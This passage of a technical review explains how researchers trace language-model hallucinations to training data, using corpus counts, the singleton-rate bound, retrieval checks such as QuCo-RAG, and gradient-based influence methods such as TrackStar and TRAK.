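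Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, agree that words which occur together in training can pull a model towards the wrong meaning, but dispute that SAT is the best way to find this. Their method follows this shift in meaning through the network's layers. In one example, a small model had to interpret "bank" in a sentence about a river, and its internal state shifted from words about rivers to words about finance. A language model rated how faithfully each method explained such errors in four models of up to about a billion parameters. The new method averaged 0.71, SAT 0.56, and the four standard attribution methods between 0.23 and 0.37. These scores are weak evidence about which method finds the real cause, because they depend on one model's judgement of written explanations.

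### Where these errors belong among the three origins

The Elton John answer is almost certainly a misrecalled fact under HALoGEN's definitions, and not a fabrication, because a corpus the size of Dolma surely gives his birthplace. It is harder to tell whether the answer is also a repeated error, since that category includes text that the model has taken out of context.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates that kind of error with "sklearn.metrics.fscore", a function that a model invented for a real Python package. The name may come from tutorials or forum posts that discuss the "F1-score", a common measure of accuracy. If so, the model moved a term from ordinary discussion into code. In the Elton John case, the model joined his name to a wrong birthplace, which it could have done even if no page made that claim. Nearly every false claim would count as repetition if these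 did, because models learn all their words from text.

Sun and colleagues also asked OLMo-7B and Llama-70B whether 10463 is prime. Both models said no and gave the factors 103 and 101. But 10463 is prime, and 103 × 101 is 10403. The models may have learned the correct factors of 10403, which differs from 10463 by one digit, although the researchers did not look for that calculation in Dolma. A search for the two factors together might find the true equation, while a search for the false one would probably find nothing.

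Errors that arise from the same association can also be labeled differently, depending on what the training data contains. OLMo-7B described Marie Alexandrine Becker, a Belgian poisoner, as a French writer born in Paris. SAT traced the connection with France to the word "bio" and parts of her first names. The birthplace is a misrecalled fact if Dolma contains an article about her and a fabrication if it contains nothing about her, even though the model would have arrived at it in the same way. Sun and colleagues also count false statements in the training data as a source of wrong associations, so their account can't by itself show whether a false claim is a misrecalled fact, a fabrication or a repeated error.

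The 2026 scheme from Tong and colleagues comes closer to classifying errors by cause. It separates errors that come from missing knowledge, wrong knowledge, distracting context and unstable reasoning. Missing knowledge roughly matches fabrications, wrong knowledge roughly matches repeated errors, and distracting context would include many misrecalled facts. Unstable reasoning, where the answer changes between attempts, has no counterpart in the corpus.

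Errors caused by distracting context may also be detectable without searching a corpus. Tong and colleagues remove the most influential keyword and ask again. A model that was following a misleading association tends to switch to the right answer, while one that was already correct more often becomes uncertain. On questions whose facts the model knew, their method ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a correct one about 91% of the time.

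Correcting the model may be harder. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (2026) attributes reasoning errors to pretraining, in which a model reuses familiar routes between facts or shortens them, and finds that some of the lost steps are hard to restore with later training. Deleting documents would not be a good remedy either. A developer can remove a page that gives the wrong opening date for a bridge, but the pages that connect Elton John with *The Lion King* are accurate, and without them the model would have less information about both.

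## Facts that appear once or never in the corpus

Unlike Elton John's birthplace, most people's birthdays probably appear in a corpus once or never. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

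Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some guessing unavoidable, and that counting how often facts appear in the corpus can predict how much. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the pretraining data, they expect a base model (pretrained but not yet post-trained) to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The 20% is hypothetical, because they did not count birthdays in a real corpus.

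### From a count of mentions to an error rate

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of someone's birthday.

| Group | People | Mentions of each birthday | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 40 | 20 | 800 |
| Obscure | 200 | 1 | 200 |

The singleton rate is the number of birthdays that occur exactly once, divided by the number of statements. Here it is 200 / 1,000, or 20%. The informal version of the claim is easy to misread as referring to the share of people whose birthday occurs only once, which is 200 / 240, or 83%.

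The singleton rate estimates how often the next birthday statement from the same sources would be about somebody new. If one of the 1,000 statements is removed, 19 copies remain if it was about a famous person, and none remain if it was about an obscure person. Statements about obscure people make up 200 of the 1,000, so about 20% of further statements should be about people who don't appear in the corpus. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

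Suppose users ask the model about people in the same proportions. In about 20% of the questions, the person's birthday is missing from the corpus. Other people's birthdays don't help, so the model can only guess one of 365 dates, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The expected error rate is 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

These errors all concern people absent from the corpus, not the 200 obscure people. A model that had memorised all 240 birthdays would still get about 20% of the questions wrong. The singletons only indicate how many people are absent.

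The argument therefore implies that a model will make false claims that no search of its training corpus will find. The corpus doesn't contain the right birthday, and Kalai and colleagues assume that every statement in it is true, so it doesn't contain the wrong one either. In HALoGEN's terms, all these errors are fabrications. Real corpora also contain false birthdays, which the model may repeat, so Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher than they would be under this assumption.

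### The conditions

The exact theorem holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the singleton rate, E is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of statements and δ is a measure of miscalibration. The third term is large for small samples. With a singleton rate of 20% and no miscalibration, a million statements guarantee an error rate of only 7.7%, while a hundred million guarantee 18%. For the 1,000 statements in the example, the theorem guarantees nothing, although the reasoning is the same.

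A model could avoid these errors by being miscalibrated. Miscalibration, δ, is the difference between two shares: the share of the model's own answers that it rates as more likely than 1 in 364, and the share of answers in the training text that it rates that way. Pretraining pushes this difference towards zero. Web pages that mention a birthday normally give the date, so a model that puts 99% of its probability on "I don't know" predicts them badly. If it spreads the remaining 1% evenly over 365 dates, its loss on each new birthday is −ln(0.01/365), or 10.5. A model that guesses, spreading all its probability evenly over the dates, has a loss of only 5.9.

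The bound therefore applies only to base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else would never make a false claim. Post-training can teach an assistant to do the same. DeepSeek-V3 was already an assistant when it invented Kalai's birthdays, so the theorem doesn't explain why it answered. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Of ten popular tests, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right raises the expected score. The tenth gives only partial credit.

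Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction in simulations, and their results fit the theorem. The rate of false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts that occurred only once. The researchers then deliberately miscalibrated the models by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus. This halved the rate of false statements in some cases.

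The facts must also be arbitrary, meaning that no rule connects them. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, contrast the year *The Shining* came out, which a model has to read somewhere, with the fact that 2.345754 is less than 8.754, which it can work out. They think scientific claims fall in between, because existing knowledge makes some new claims more plausible than others. If a tenth of the plausible new claims are true, a model will make one discovery for every nine false claims. In their experiments, models trained on data with more once-seen facts correctly predicted more chemical formulas and DNA changes missing from the training data. A claim absent from the corpus may therefore be true.

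Copying between websites makes the formula hard to apply to a real corpus. If a second site had copied each of the 200 obscure birthdays, no birthday would occur exactly once, and the predicted error rate would fall to zero. But the corpus would still cover only 240 people, and the model would be no better at guessing anyone else's birthday. A useful count would have to treat copies as one statement and recognise the same birthday in different wording.

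### Accuracy and document counts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, did one of the first large counts of facts in real training data. They used software to find the names of people, places and things in five text collections, including C4, the Pile and the English part of ROOTS. For each quiz question, they then counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born.

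BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model trained on ROOTS, answered about 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, and more than 55% when ten thousand did. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia page did best on the questions with few such documents, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the model's low accuracy on them.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested the influence of groups of documents directly. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, then retrained it without any document that mentioned both names for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of C4. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many such documents and changed little on those that had had few, which the original model already answered badly. The documents therefore helped cause the correct answers, but the experiment doesn't show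 where the wrong answers came from.

These results concern a different group of facts from those in the singleton argument. Kandpal and colleagues discarded any question with no matching documents, because they assumed that their software had missed a name, so the errors they measured are on facts that the corpus probably contains. Of the 300 matching documents they read, 33% contained enough information to answer the question. If that share also holds for rare questions, and if the documents are independent, at least one of ten matching documents would contain the answer about 98% of the time (1 − 0.67¹⁰). BLOOM still got three out of four of these rare questions wrong.

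So most of these errors were probably misremembered facts. The singleton argument leaves them out because it assumes the model has a perfect memory. Its 20% is therefore a minimum, which models with imperfect memories will exceed. BLOOM is an old model, and newer ones may remember rare facts better.

The counts also support using proxy corpora for this purpose. Ranking the questions by number of matching documents gave nearly the same order in all five collections, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A subject that is obscure in one is usually obscure in the others. The comparison covered only questions with a match, so it doesn't show that a fact missing from one collection is missing from all.

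### Counts as a warning sign

If models often get rare facts wrong, a low count in the training corpus might warn users about a false answer. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, using two RedPajama-INCITE models (3 billion and 7 billion parameters) and an index of their 1.3-trillion-token pretraining corpus. The questions came from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, two sets of general-knowledge questions, and from CoQA, where a supplied passage contains the answer.

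For each question, the researchers averaged the counts of all runs of one to five tokens, and of key phrases that GPT-4o picked out. For each answer, they counted runs of one and two tokens and the answer as a whole. They compared these counts with the average log probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, a common measure of confidence.

Common phrases outweigh rare ones in averages of this kind. One question is about who wrote the *Communist Manifesto*, published on 21 February 1848. The corpus contains "Manifesto" about 1.6 million times and "21, 1848" about 4,600 times, so the average gives almost no information about how often the date appears.

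The counts alone were weak predictors of whether an answer was correct. For the two general-knowledge sets, a random correct answer had a higher question count than a random false one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The model's own probabilities did better. The next table shows how accurately simple classifiers separated the 7-billion-parameter model's correct answers from its false ones, in samples that were half correct and half false.

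| Questions | Cutoff on the model's probability | Decision tree, probability only | Decision tree, probability and counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.2% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | 64.2% | 58.8% | 72.7% |
| CoQA | 69.7% | 71.2% | 72.8% |

The counts add one or two percentage points on TriviaQA and CoQA, about as much as the results varied from run to run. Even this gain may overstate the counts' value, because the last column also uses the probability the model gave to the question.

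The large gain on NQ-Open is less reliable than it looks. All the NQ-Open averages are close to multiples of 1/165, which suggests that each of the five runs had only 33 test questions. Zhang and colleagues also found that one classifier used the counts to recognise replies that contained only the label that introduces a question. These replies are scored as false in this test, although they make no claim.

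People wrote the NQ-Open questions, yet 21% of the four-token sequences in them and 44% of the five-token sequences appear nowhere in the 1.3-trillion-token corpus. One missing sequence is "asked king to send him". Ordinary new sentences often contain sequences that are in no document, so the absence of a model's exact wording is poor evidence that its claim is false. Counting names that occur near each other avoids much of this problem.

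### Checking claims while the model writes

*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses counts of names to decide when a model should look something up. It gets these counts from infini-gram's index of OLMo 2's pretraining data.

1. Before the model answers, the system counts how often the names in the question occur in the corpus. If the average is below 1,000, it searches Wikipedia and adds three passages to the prompt.
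2. After each sentence, a small language model extracts the claims, each consisting of two names and a relation between them.
3. If the two names never occur within 1,000 tokens of each other in the corpus, the system searches Wikipedia for the first name and the relation. The model then rewrites the sentence.

In one example, the model had to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The title is rare, so the system searched first, and the model correctly identified the director as Xawery Żuławski. It then said his mother was "Anna Żuławski". The two names never appear together in the corpus, so the system searched for "Xawery Żuławski mother", and the model corrected the answer to Małgorzata Braunek.

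The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. "Best rival" is the best of the other retrieval methods.

| Model | 2WikiMultihopQA, no retrieval | Best rival | QuCo-RAG | HotpotQA, no retrieval | Best rival | QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 20.1 | 25.3 | 32.7 | 22.6 | 29.7 | 35.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 28.5 | 29.7 | 41.7 | 24.4 | 29.7 | 35.0 |
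| OLMo 2 32B | 33.3 | 37.4 | 46.8 | 22.0 | 30.8 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.5 | 33.5 | 38.4 | 20.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 26.4 | 35.9 | 50.0 | 21.6 | 38.6 | 41.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.7 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 40.1 | 38.8 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5-chat | 50.1 | 51.0 | 59.7 | 37.7 | 42.9 | 48.4 |

Only the OLMo 2 rows use the model's own training data. The gains on the other four models suggest that the corpus is a workable proxy for their training data, as expected from the similar rankings in Kandpal's five collections.

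It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the counts. QuCo-RAG also searches with better queries, because it leaves out the name that the model may have made up, while some rival methods search for the false name. More searching may also help. When Min and colleagues made the system flag any pair of names that occurred together fewer than 20 times, accuracy for the 7B model rose from 32.7% to 34.3%, and searches rose from 2.61 to 3.23 per question. Running the same queries after randomly chosen sentences would separate these effects, but they report no such control.

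Their error analysis is more informative about false claims. They sampled 200 wrong answers from each question set, and GPT-5.2 marked 385 false sentences in them. The check had flagged 190 of these, or 49%. In 123 of the 195 it missed, the two names occur together in the corpus, but the model stated the wrong relation between them. These errors resemble the ones that arise from associations in true text.

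To catch more false sentences, Min and colleagues also flagged a sentence if its claim, written as first name, relation and second name, never occurred in the corpus as an exact phrase. This raised the share of false sentences flagged to 79%. But if almost half of the five-token runs in real questions are missing from a corpus of over a trillion tokens, the exact phrase will often be missing for true claims too. The number of searches rose by 39% on one question set and 51% on the other, while accuracy rose by only about two points. The analysis covered only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how many true sentences either check would flag.

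### What a low count can and cannot show

When a model links a name to a date and the corpus never mentions them together, the model probably guessed. A guess is more likely if the answer changes between attempts, as DeepSeek-V3's did, because a model that had learned one false date would tend to repeat it. But a count of joint mentions can miss some. Min and colleagues note that their system treats "NYC" and "New York City" as different names, so a true claim can have a count of zero.

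A low but nonzero count is harder to interpret. BLOOM answered about a quarter of the questions correctly when only about ten documents mentioned both names, so rarity alone doesn't make an answer false. If the answer is false, we can't tell from the count whether the model never learned the fact or learned it and failed to recall it.

A low count also doesn't identify a document that misled the model. Databases often use 1 January as a placeholder for an unknown date, which may be why DeepSeek-V3 gave it as Kalai's birthday. If so, the documents that influenced the answer would be records of other people, and a search for Kalai's name would miss them.

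## Tracing 5,415 facts by gradients instead of words

Documents can influence an answer without naming its subject. For example, DeepSeek-V3 may have guessed 1 January as a birthday because of database records about other people. Finding such documents requires measuring how each one changes the model, regardless of its words. Training on a text shifts the model's parameters in a direction that researchers can calculate from the gradient. If a document and an answer shift them in similar directions, training on the document makes the answer more likely.

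### Early attempts at tracing facts

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) proposed fact tracing, the task of identifying the training examples that taught a model a particular fact. To get facts with known sources, they trained Google's multilingual model mT5 further on Wikipedia sentences labelled with the facts they state. They kept the questions that the model answered wrongly before this training and correctly afterwards. For each question, a good tracing method should rank the sentences that state the tested fact above all others.

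The main gradient method, TracIn, compares the gradients of a question and a training sentence at several saved stages of training and adds up the results. The comparison method, BM25, is the word-overlap formula that OLMoTrace uses for ranking, and it doesn't use the model. Each method ranked only the true sources and about 300 decoys, to save computation. BM25 had a mean reciprocal rank of 77.6 out of 100, while the best version of TracIn reached 62.4. On invented facts, where questions and sentences had fewer words in common, TracIn scored 100 and BM25 scored 87.7.

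One problem for TracIn is saturation. When a model already predicts a word with probability p, the gradient from that word is proportional to 1 − p, so it is fifty times smaller at 99% than at 50%. Examples of a fact that the model learned early therefore produce only small gradients when these are calculated later. The pretraining data of mT5 included all of Wikipedia, so the model may already have partly learned some of the facts that were supposed to be new.

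In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated influence for models with billions of parameters. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grosse's team found the scores depended more on surface features of the text than on its meaning. Studies at this scale searched only a sample of the training data for fewer than 100 model outputs. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues searched an entire corpus for thousands of facts in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024).

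### The influence formula

The loss on a text is the −log p penalty added up over its tokens. The gradient of the loss has one number for each parameter, which is how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient.

Influence functions come from statistics, where they estimate how much a result would change if one observation counted slightly more. Suppose that training gave document z a little extra weight, ε. The parameters would then settle at a slightly different point, shifted by

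−ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the document and H is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. Where the loss curves sharply, the rest of the corpus holds the parameters in place and one document can't move them far, so H⁻¹ shrinks its push in those directions. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the loss on an answer q gives the change in the answer's loss. Dropping ε and the minus sign leaves the influence score:

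influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A positive score means that extra weight on the document would make the answer more likely.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, where no small change to the parameters would lower the loss. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that developers rarely train language models that far. The Hessian is also too large to calculate. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it would have 64 quintillion entries, so every practical method uses an approximation.

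A made-up model with two parameters shows how such a comparison works. When asked when the Golden Gate Bridge opened, the model answers "1937", and the gradient of that answer is (10, 2). Nearly all text has large gradients for the first parameter, typically around 10. The second parameter matters mostly for the dates of bridges, and its gradients are typically around 1. Dividing by these typical sizes turns the answer's gradient into (1, 2). The table compares three pages with it.

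| Page | Gradient | Product with the answer | Gradient after dividing | Product with the answer | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long page on another topic | (60, 2) | 604 | (6, 2) | 10 | 0.71 |
| Short page with the right date | (10, 3) | 106 | (1, 3) | 7 | 0.99 |
| Short page with a wrong date | (10, −2) | 96 | (1, −2) | −3 | −0.60 |

The product multiplies the two gradients number by number and adds the results, so the long page scores 10 × 60 + 2 × 2 = 604. It beats the others because its gradient is large. Dividing the first number in each gradient by 10 and the second by 1 has the same effect as a Hessian with 100 and 1 on its diagonal. This shows that the page with the wrong date pushes against the answer, but the long page still has the highest product. The cosine also divides by the lengths of the two gradients, leaving only their directions, so the page with the right date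 comes first.

### How TrackStar compares a passage with an answer

TrackStar, the method from Chang and colleagues, applies the same kind of corrections to a real model. For a passage or an answer z it calculates

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z) / √V),

and the influence score is the cosine between G for the passage and G for the answer.

The method starts with the loss gradient, ∇L(z). The loss covers every token of a training passage but only the answer to a question. For the prompt "Carleton College is located in the following country:", only the loss on "USA" counts.

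V is an estimate of each parameter's average squared gradient, which the training program already keeps to adjust the size of its steps. Dividing by √V puts all parameters on a common scale, as dividing by 10 and 1 did in the example.

P is a random projection that compresses the gradient. Storing the full gradients of C4's 365 million passages would take about 12 million terabytes at four bytes per number. The projection replaces the 8 billion numbers in each gradient with 65,536, each a random weighted sum of many of the originals. Products between compressed gradients stay close to those between the full ones because the errors from the random weights mostly cancel out. Chang and colleagues divided the model's 32 layers into eight groups, split each group's parameters into two matrices, and compressed each matrix's gradient to a 64-by-64 grid of numbers.

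The compressed index takes 87 terabytes, and each passage needs only one gradient calculation, which can be reused for every later question. At the same size per token, an index of OLMo 2's 4.6 trillion tokens would take about 2,500 terabytes, compared with 32 for infini-gram's word index.

R takes the place of the Hessian. To calculate it, TrackStar multiplies every pair of numbers in a text's compressed gradient and adds up these products over many texts. Directions that many texts share get large values in R, and multiplying a gradient by R^(−1/2) shrinks its components in those directions. TrackStar corrects the gradients of both the passage and the answer this way, so their product contains R⁻¹, just as the influence formula contains H⁻¹.

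When Chang and colleagues calculated R from training passages alone, the top results often imitated the wording of the prompt. They therefore used a mixture:

R = λ R(questions) + (1 − λ) R(training),

with λ at 0.90 or 0.99 depending on the texts searched. This shrinks whatever all the questions have in common, such as the phrase "is located in the following country", and leaves more of what is specific to each fact.

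Finally, TrackStar scales both gradients to unit length, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. In the tests on Wikipedia sentences, this step helped more than any other, raising the mean reciprocal rank of a simple gradient comparison from 6.4 to 26.6. Without it, the searches often returned long, irrelevant passages like the first page in the example.

### Searching Wikipedia sentences and all of C4

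Chang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on two passes over the English part of C4, which has 160 billion tokens by their count. The facts came from T-REx, a collection extracted automatically from Wikipedia. Each fact links two names, as in "Carleton College, country, USA". The researchers wrote a prompt for each of 97 relation types, and the model completed 32.4% of 1.2 million facts correctly.

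They chose 5,415 facts to trace. To balance common and rare facts, they counted the C4 passages that mention both names in each fact and drew up to 1,000 facts from each of six ranges, from 1–10 passages up to 100,000–1,000,000. The model answered about 71% of these facts correctly, but they had limited the number of facts that their models got wrong, so the sample is a poor guide to how often the model is wrong in general.

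They searched for sources in 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia, where about 2.5 sentences on average state each fact, and in all of C4. Nobody had marked which C4 passages state which facts, so they used a language model to label them. People checked 100 passages the model had accepted and 100 it had rejected, and found that it was wrong about 13% of the first group and 11% of the second.

The researchers compared TrackStar with BM25, with Gecko, a Google model that finds texts with similar meanings, and with TRAK, an earlier gradient method. They measured how highly each method ranked documents that state the fact. They also used a "tail-patch" test of influence, in which they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved document and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They started again from the finished model for each document and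 averaged the changes over the top ten documents for every fact.

The table gives the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the share of facts with a supporting document among the top ten, and the tail-patch gain in percentage points.

| Method | Wikipedia: MRR | Wikipedia: top ten | Wikipedia: tail-patch | C4: MRR | C4: top ten | C4: tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 59.2 | 77.3% | +0.41 | 68.7 | 84.5% | +0.83 |
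| Gecko | 62.0 | 79.4% | +0.31 | 63.6 | 82.6% | +0.54 |
| TRAK | 0.1 | 0.1% | −0.02 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| TrackStar | 36.5 | 49.6% | +0.90 | 33.8 | 51.5% | +2.11 |

BM25 and Gecko were much better than TrackStar at finding documents that state the fact, although neither uses the model being traced. TrackStar was more than twice as good as either at finding documents that move the model towards the answer. Even the Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52 points, less than the documents TrackStar retrieved. The two kinds of document overlap, since TrackStar's top ten results from C4 included a supporting passage for about half the facts.

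### How far to trust the tail-patch test

The tail-patch test favours gradient methods. A training step on document z moves the parameters roughly along −∇L(z)/√V, so the answer's loss changes by roughly the dot product of that step with ∇L(q). TrackStar ranks documents by a closely related product, so its win here is less surprising than BM25's win at finding supporting documents. But the test didn't guarantee that TrackStar would win. A plain dot product should predict the effect of one step better than a cosine does, yet on C4 it chose passages that raised the probability by only 0.04 points. Chang and colleagues conclude that TrackStar's corrections remove noise.

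The test also measures how a document would change the finished model, which may differ from how it changed the model when the model first trained on it. A page that taught the model a fact early in training may have little effect on the finished model, just as a correct answer with a probability of 99% produces almost no gradient.

Removing documents and training again is a more direct test. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) ran this test at a small scale. TRAK approximates a neural network with logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model that has a known formula for the effect of removing an example. On the Wikipedia benchmark from Akyürek and colleagues, TRAK reached a mean reciprocal rank of 42, well below BM25's 77.

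Park and colleagues then chose 50 questions that a small version of mT5 had learned to answer, removed documents from its additional training data, and repeated that training. Accuracy fell by 34% without the documents that TRAK ranked highest and by 10% without those BM25 ranked highest. Removing every document that the benchmark lists as stating the facts lowered accuracy by only 12%.

So the model could often answer correctly even without the documents that were supposed to have taught it. The benchmark's list of those documents, which was produced partly by a program, may have missed some. The model may also have inferred some facts from others. Akyürek and colleagues give the example that a sentence saying Barack Obama was born in Honolulu can teach a model that he was born in Hawaii. Either explanation would make it harder to trace a false claim by deleting the pages that contain it.

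TRAK's collapse in the larger test shows that good results on small benchmarks may not hold at scale. Chang and colleagues measured a mean reciprocal rank of 40.1 when TRAK had to choose from about 300 decoys, close to Park and colleagues' result, but only 0.1 with all 19.6 million sentences. They attribute the drop to the lack of scaling to unit length and to a correction that TRAK applies to whole passages instead of individual tokens.

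### Influential documents that state no fact

Many of the documents that TrackStar ranked highest contain only part of the fact. These are the top-ranked C4 passages for four correct answers.

| Prompt and answer | Top-ranked passage |
|---|---|
| Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa | A biography of a politics professor called Alemayehu G. Mariam |
| Disneyland is named after Walt Disney | An account of how Gerlaw City got its name from Robert Gerlaw |
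| Lars Johansson speaks Swedish | A family history of Lars Johan Larsson, born in 1849 |
| Jean-Baptiste Forest was born in Paris | An article about Jean-Baptiste Le Divelec, who turned a Stanley Kubrick film into animated images |

The professor's biography may strengthen a link between the name Alemayehu and Ethiopia. The page about Gerlaw City has no information about Disneyland, but it shows the pattern of a place being named after a person with a similar name. A model that has learned enough such patterns can guess a correct answer without having learned the fact. It would presumably make the same guess about an Alemayehu who died in London, and be wrong. The "Elton John" answer that Sun and colleagues traced in OLMo may have arisen similarly.

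Other passages support an answer in two steps. For the native language of the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage says he was born in Amsterdam. Some results are probably noise, such as the top one for the city where Cadillac began, a page about a gaming podcast.

For facts whose two names occur together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the top ten passages state the fact, and roughly another 40% mention at least part of one of the names. These partial matches are more common for rarer facts. TrackStar found supporting passages more easily for larger models and later in training, so more capable models may rely more on documents that state a fact. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether the gap would close in larger ones.

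To test this by retraining, Sindlinger and colleagues first trained a small model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested it on multiple-choice questions about facts whose two names appear together in at least ten sentences. They then removed every sentence they could find that contained both names of a fact the model had learned, as well as sentences containing only one of the names if that name was fairly rare. A model trained on the remaining text scored 17.3%, compared with 20.5% for the original model.

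The original model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts, and the retrained model lost only 261 of them, so roughly 400 facts survived the removal of nearly all the sentences that could have stated them. The retrained model may have guessed these from names and common answers, but the filter may also have missed some sentences that spelled the names differently.

There is good reason to believe that the removed sentences mattered for the 261 lost facts. But only 19% of the top ten results from an influence method related to Grosse's contained both names, while 66% contained only one. The researchers also found many fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute these to scaling to unit length, the correction that helped TrackStar most, because it gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

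### Tracing wrong answers

All the results in the large table concern correct answers. If the model gave the wrong country for a park, TrackStar still searched for documents that pushed it towards the right country. This can identify documents that would help the model learn the truth, but not the source of its mistake.

Chang and colleagues ran a separate search on 1,592 answers counted as wrong, using the model's own answers. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the top ten C4 passages stated the model's answer. Many of these answers were correct rather than errors repeated from C4. The model gave Ricky Gervais's occupation as actor when the reference answer was comedian, and he is both. It placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom when the reference answer was Australia, and both countries have one.

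Chang and colleagues removed the clearly ambiguous cases and the replies that didn't fit the prompt from their public collection of wrong answers, leaving 966. The 28.5% comes from the full set, which suggests that the share of genuine repeated errors is smaller. But TrackStar also misses many documents. In the main test, it found a supporting passage in its top ten for only 51.5% of the facts, while BM25 found one for 84.5%. Searching C4 for the false answers with BM25 would give a better estimate of how many appear there.

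Most of the passages found for wrong answers only partly matched those answers. When asked what language "Présent" is in, the model answered English, but the reference answer is French. One of the top passages for this answer is a series of website notices saying that an entry is "only available in" various languages, most often English. The passage doesn't mention "Présent" or state anything false, so a search for the claim would not find it, even if it did influence the answer.

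It is hard to tell whether the passage explains the error, because it might also make "French" more likely. Sindlinger and colleagues use a contrast that could settle this. They subtract a document's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one, which removes whatever pushes towards both. For a false claim, the subtraction would run the other way:

contrast(z) = influence(z, false answer) − influence(z, correct answer).

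A document with a large positive contrast pushes the model towards "English" more than towards "French". Computing the contrast requires both answers, which we have once a reference source has contradicted the model. Chang and colleagues report tail-patch results only for correct answers, so they don't show whether another training step on the passages behind a mistake would make that mistake more likely.

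A training step on the Wikipedia sentences TrackStar chose raised the probability of the correct answer by 1.42 points for facts the model had gotten wrong and 0.69 points for facts it had gotten right. BM25's choices showed the same pattern, so the difference probably arises because a model has more room to improve on facts it gets wrong.

These experiments also leave out fabrications almost entirely. Every fact in the sample has at least one C4 passage that mentions both names, because the researchers sampled facts by how many such passages there were. Many of the wrong answers are therefore probably misrecalled facts. For a fabrication, influence methods could at most find the pages that make certain guesses more likely.

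### What influence scores are good for

The gap between supporting and influential documents has led researchers to ask what attribution should be for. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) separates corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support an output, from contributive attribution, which finds the data that shaped the model's behaviour. A reader checking a claim needs corroborative attribution, and BM25 may be the better tool for that, even if TrackStar is better for a developer who wants to know why the model made the claim.

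This distinction explains some of the conflicting results. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25 beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses on others. BM25 searches for matching words, so it has an advantage on benchmarks that treat the sentences stating a fact as the right answers.

Disagreement between methods becomes a practical problem when money or blame depends on the result. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses using attribution to credit and pay the people whose work trained a model, and calls for methods that are cheaper and more faithful to the model. Under TrackStar's ranking, the owner of the page on Gerlaw City would have a stronger claim to payment for the answer about Disneyland than someone who wrote a lower-ranked history of the park. *On Representational and Functional Alignment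 of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a newer method, designed to reduce computation, that doesn't calculate a gradient for every document. It adjusts one copy of the model towards an output and another away from it, then looks for documents on which the two copies have different losses. The paper reports good agreement with models retrained from scratch.

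Matlin and colleagues think attribution is most useful for deciding what future models should train on. They argue that developers should use influence scores to find which properties make text useful, then test those properties on new data against methods of choosing text that need less computation. They accept that their position fails if those methods do just as well for the same total computation.

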